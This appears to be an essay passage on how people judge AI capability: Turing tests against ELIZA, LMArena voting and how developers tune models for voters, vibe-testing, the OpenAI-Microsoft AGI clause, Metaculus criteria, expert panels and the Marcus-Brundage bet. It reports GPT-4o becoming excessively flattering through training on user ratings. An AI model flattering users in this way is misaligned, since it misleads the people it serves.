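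ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules and understands nothing. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an earlier paper from the same research, explains why the researchers included it. A machine can do well either because it imitates people well or because the interrogators are easily fooled, and ELIZA would fool careless interrogators too. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing.

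Some people who chose ELIZA as the human had a reason, such as one who didn't think an AI would be so rude. They had learned from modern chatbots to expect machines to be polite, which misled them when they met a different kind of machine. The online workers were right only about 73% of the time against ELIZA, a program from 1966, so Turing's forecast of 70% accuracy was modest.

Most interrogators didn't test for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange or tried to make the machine abandon its instructions, but few did so. People who knew a lot about language models or frequently used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting the machine. Kahneman and Klein's second condition may explain this, since somebody who uses a chatbot every day always knows that it is a chatbot and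 so gets no practice at telling it from a person.

### Voting for the better answer

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, collects impressions on a far larger scale. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how it works. A user types any prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the more helpful answer. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. The chance that model A wins a vote against model B is roughly:

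1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%.

Voting of this kind avoids two common weaknesses of personal impressions. Users don't know which company made an answer, so the company's reputation can't sway them, and with thousands of voters one person's odd taste hardly matters. But voters don't have to check the answers. Someone who asks about tax law because they don't know it can judge only which answer reads better. Adding more voters also doesn't remove a preference that most of them share.

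In 2024 the site's operators estimated how style affected votes and found that length mattered more than formatting such as lists and headings. They then offered rankings that adjust for both. The adjustment is useful but imperfect, because extra length sometimes makes an answer better, and removing its whole effect could penalise a model for being thorough.

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this probably contributed. It also said that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. These ratings came from ChatGPT, not LMArena, but both platforms' ratings record what a user prefers at the moment of reading.

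A developer can therefore gain by learning what voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models may become overfitted to the kinds of question and format popular on the site. In the best-known example, Meta tuned the version of Llama 4 that voters saw for conversation and released a different version to the public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also objected to the site's rules. It reported that LMArena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena's operators replied that it is not unfair for a company to choose to submit more models than its rivals.

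Luck can explain only a small part of a 100-point gain. If ten identical models received 3,000 votes each, the luckiest would be rated about 10 points too high, and that error would shrink as new votes came in. Most of the gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the versions. So the published version's rating may accurately measure its popularity with these voters. But a company that can test ten versions learns more about these voters' taste than a company that tests one, and a reader who treats the rating as a measure of general ability will overrate the first company's model.

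### What users noticed before the tests did

The flattering GPT-4o also counts in favour of personal judgement. Before the release, some of OpenAI's experienced testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery, looked good. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had worked with many earlier versions and, like the nurses, could tell that something had changed before anyone had a test for it.

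Users of Anthropic's Claude had a similar experience in August and September 2025, when many complained that its answers had got worse. Some users always think a model has got worse, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It eventually found three separate faults in the software that ran the models, and admitted that its evaluations had missed the damage users were describing.

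It is harder to find a case in which users noticed an advance before it showed up in benchmark scores. The technologist on Conffab who thought that AI tools changed in kind around December 2025 may have been right, but benchmark scores were also rising quickly at the time. The same writer praised one assistant for "an immediacy, an always-on quality", which a benchmark of separate tasks would not measure, however much it matters to a user.

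We also hear more about hunches that proved correct than about the rest, so we can't judge from a few good examples how often users are right. Those examples do show that users can notice a fault nobody thought to test for. This is an advantage over a benchmark, which can reveal only the kinds of failure its makers designed it to test for.

Many people now deliberately run informal tests of models. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed mainly technical users about "vibe-testing", which it describes as judging a model by trying one's own prompts or tasks. Of those who answered, 82% had done it. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared different models' answers side by side. They looked for much the same things that they thought benchmarks leave out.

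Trying models on their own work teaches users about the tasks they care about, and comparing answers side by side relies less on memory than forming an overall impression does. However, people who compare models at home usually know which model gave which answer, and they often stop after a few prompts. If one model gives the better answer 60% of the time, a user who makes ten comparisons has only about a 63% chance of seeing it win the majority, with a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance that the worse model wins. With 100 comparisons, the better model comes out ahead about 97% of the time.

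### Making impressions better evidence

A user can get most of the benefit of LMArena's design by asking a colleague to remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. It also helps to include answers from an old, weak model, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA. If the user doesn't rate those answers lower, either the questions are too easy or the user isn't reading carefully, and their ratings of the strong models mean little.

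Users should write down their questions, and what would count as a failure, before they see any answers. Otherwise they can easily excuse a mistake by a model they like, or decide afterwards that a question was unfair. People also tend to choose questions on subjects they enjoy. They could find less comfortable ones with a "premortem", a method that Klein designed for business plans and that he and Kahneman recommend. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. A firm about to rely on an AI system could do the same and turn each imagined cause into a test question.

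Several judges are better than one, provided they score independently before talking to each other. Suppose each judge's score is typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of nine judges is typically wrong by only about 3 points. If they share a taste for confident prose and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is still wrong by about 7.5 points, and adding more judges can't bring it below 7. Judges from different professions would probably help more than a larger number from the same one.

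Users should also try each task several times, because one success is weak evidence of reliability. They should record every attempt, since people remember a brilliant answer or an absurd mistake more easily than twenty ordinary results.

People can test whether AI saves them time by copying METR's method and tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it. But one person would need to do many tasks to get a clear answer. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its estimate was uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With 20 equally varied tasks, the uncertainty would be roughly 65 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Colleagues who do similar work could pool their results to reduce the uncertainty.

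Users who must stick to prepared questions can't follow up on something odd. They could therefore use a system freely first, then write the fixed questions about whatever they noticed. Researchers did much the same with the nurses' hunches. They asked the nurses about particular babies and worked out which signs had alerted them, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. They confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital, then wrote a training programme to teach newcomers to recognise them.

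## Panels, forecasts, bets and contracts that must decide

Most users never have to decide whether a system is AGI, but somebody eventually has to if two companies sign a contract that depends on the answer or two people bet on it. Forecasters also need an answer to tell whose forecast was right.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that the prefix meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's mission, since the founders thought AGI too important to belong to one company. It adds that OpenAI's own board would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

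*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the public learned the contract's definition only when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The definition is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's Charter and is just as vague about what "most" means, but it requires a single "highly autonomous system", which rules out a collection of narrow programs.

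The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* likens the clause to Justice Stewart's remark about obscenity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the clause did specify what the system had to be better at. But the article also asks whether anyone could measure this before people had put the system to work, or while laws were slowing its use. A contract can't easily wait for that evidence if rights depend on the date.

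According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, under a later agreement, from 2023, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Someone would have to judge whether a system could make that much in the future. People often describe this as a test an accountant could apply, but an accountant can only count profits a company has already made.

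In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). Six months later, they amended the agreement again.

| What was at stake | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
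| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, but the announcement didn't name the panel's members, the people who would choose them or the criteria they would apply. These details mattered because the two companies' financial interests conflicted. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. In a year with revenue of $50 billion, for example, that would be $10 billion. OpenAI would therefore have gained a lot from an early decision that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one.

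On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged. Both seem to have lapsed on 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman confirmed this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", and Siegler quotes a report that gives his answer in similar terms.

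The clause lasted almost seven years, and nobody used it to rule on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The difficulty of defining AGI may not be why the companies dropped it, because they had other reasons to renegotiate. The April agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and Directions on Microsoft notes that Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Whatever the companies' motive, replacing the clause with a date gave them a condition they can both check without hiring experts.

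They ended the clause shortly before it might have caused a dispute. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman said at the Astra briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Huxiu reports that at about the same time, Altman told TIME the company was not quite there, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put it at 80% of the way. Under the October terms, before any expert looked at the model, lawyers might have argued about whether OpenAI had declared AGI at all.

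### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and later see how accurate they were. Each question needs resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the answer. In the site's two best-known questions about AGI, people forecast when a single system will meet every item on a list.

| Question | What the system must do | How the item has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Badly: the contest last took place in 2019 |
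| | Score at least 90% on Winogrande or a similar test, which asks what a word such as "it" refers to | Badly: specially trained models had passed 90% by 2022 |
| | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Badly: the score is now easy, but the limit on training data is not |
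| | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Fairly well |
| First general AI system | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it | Well |
| | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions | Well |
| | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 90% on average | Badly: some of the questions are faulty |
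| | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Badly: the problems came from public websites |

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in a game. This keeps a developer from joining four narrow programs together and calling the result general.

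The SAT item shows how a sensible rule can become an obstacle. The limit of ten exams was meant to ensure that the system could do mathematics and hadn't memorised the test. Then developers began training models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section in 2023. A strict reader would still have to fail GPT-4 and nearly every model since, although few people now doubt that the best of them can do school mathematics.

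MMLU has the opposite problem, because a model can lose marks for correct answers. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the 75% that the Metaculus criteria require in every subject. A high average is much easier to reach, and OpenAI reported one above 90% for its model o1 in 2024.

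On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The robot requirement probably accounts for much of the four-year gap. The medians also partly reflect how forecasters expect Metaculus to apply its criteria. Someone who expects it to waive the limit on SAT exams should give an earlier date than someone who expects a strict reading, even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

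A later Metaculus question has only one item on its list, a Turing test of at least two hours in which the judges and the human contestants are all experts on how AI systems fail. The system passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human contestants. With five human contestants, half the judges need to rate it above only one of them. The system would still pass if the other half correctly picked out the machine, which is three times the rate expected from guessing among six candidates. The test is very demanding, but the pass mark is lenient. Metaculus' administrators decide whether the test was well designed.

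### Asking when a panel will agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with unusually good forecasting records, uses a panel instead of a list of tests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI for the panel as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

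The median answer in April and May 2026 was an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Those years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the date at which a typical expert would give even odds is later than 2050.

These forecasts are about two decades later than the ones on Metaculus, but the two groups don't necessarily disagree about AI. Matching the best professionals in every office job is much harder than passing four tests, so the same person could expect a robot to build the Ferrari in 2032 and expect that experts won't call any system "AGI" until 2050.

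### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed their bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
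5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

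If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if he has a 91% chance of winning. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need about an 89% chance of success. They are neither, and the three prize-level tasks matter most. AI can fail only two tasks, so Brundage loses if it fails all three of those, even if it does everything else perfectly. (He may of course have accepted poor odds to draw attention to how fast he expected AI to improve.)

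The bet is still open. A few days after saying he knew of no AI that had done any of the tasks, Marcus published a ten-point definition of AGI and said Astra met only one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The article doesn't list the points, so they may differ from the tasks in the bet.

Either way, Marcus is a party to the bet and a panel of judges has the final say, with plenty to interpret. Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but those are small puzzles on a grid, and the fourth task covers "almost any" video game. Systems have turned some difficult proofs into a form that a computer can check, but the tenth task covers any proof. The seventh and eighth depend almost entirely on taste. A new novel can be as good as a Pulitzer winner without winning, and the Pulitzer itself depends on the judgement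 of a small jury.

### Fixed criteria against panels

A list of criteria is easier to forecast than a panel's vote, at least while the items still mean what their author intended. A forecaster can look up the best score on a benchmark, see how fast it is rising and make an estimate. Forecasting a vote in 2050 requires guessing what AI will be able to do, who will be on the panel and what they will expect of machines. People who have lived with capable systems for twenty years may expect more of them than we would.

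The size of a panel also matters. Suppose 40% of experts would call a system AGI. A panel of five experts picked at random has a 32% chance of a majority voting yes, a panel of 25 has a 15% chance, and a panel of 101 has about a 2% chance. A small panel can therefore give the wrong idea of what experts think even if nobody has tried to influence it.

People can game both procedures, but in different ways. A developer who knows the criteria can train for them. If a lot of money depended on assembling the model Ferrari, some company would buy hundreds of the kits and train its system on them. It is harder to train a system to please judges who choose their own tasks, though developers have done it with LMArena's voters. A company can more easily influence the panellists themselves, by showing them its best demonstrations, restricting what they may try, or employing them. Many of the people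 who know most about frontier AI systems have worked for, or own shares in, the companies that build them.

Panels cope better with surprises. The limit on SAT exams in the Metaculus questions was set without expecting models to read most of the internet, and it now tests something that hardly matters. A panel would simply ignore it. But a panel that can ignore an outdated rule can also raise the standard whenever a system gets close. Bets and contracts exist partly to prevent that, so Marcus, for example, can't add an eleventh task to his bet in 2027.

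The choice of judges may matter more than anything else. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator and the two appointees pick a third. If the AGI panel had worked like this and both companies had chosen people who favoured their side, the third expert alone would have decided a question worth billions of dollars. That expert would have relied on personal judgement, much as Tyler Cowen did with o3. But the expert would also have had a contract to read, evidence from both sides and colleagues to answer to, which would have constrained that judgement much as the *Miller* test constrains that of jurors.

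Written criteria still require personal judgement. To apply Metaculus' lists, someone has to decide what "reliably" passing a Turing test means and what is "equivalent" to a model Ferrari. If people dispute whether a system meets the criteria, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can settle the matter by majority vote. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who writes, certifies and can revise any threshold for AGI, and here the question's author does much of this. That does little harm when only forecasters' scores are at stake, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would have let the other have this much control.

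Combining written tasks with judges, as the bet does, is probably better than using either alone, since the tasks limit what the judges can demand and the judges can handle unforeseen cases. A contract would also need an end date in case no decision is reached. The October 2025 agreement had one for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which would have expired after 2030 even without a verdict from the panel.
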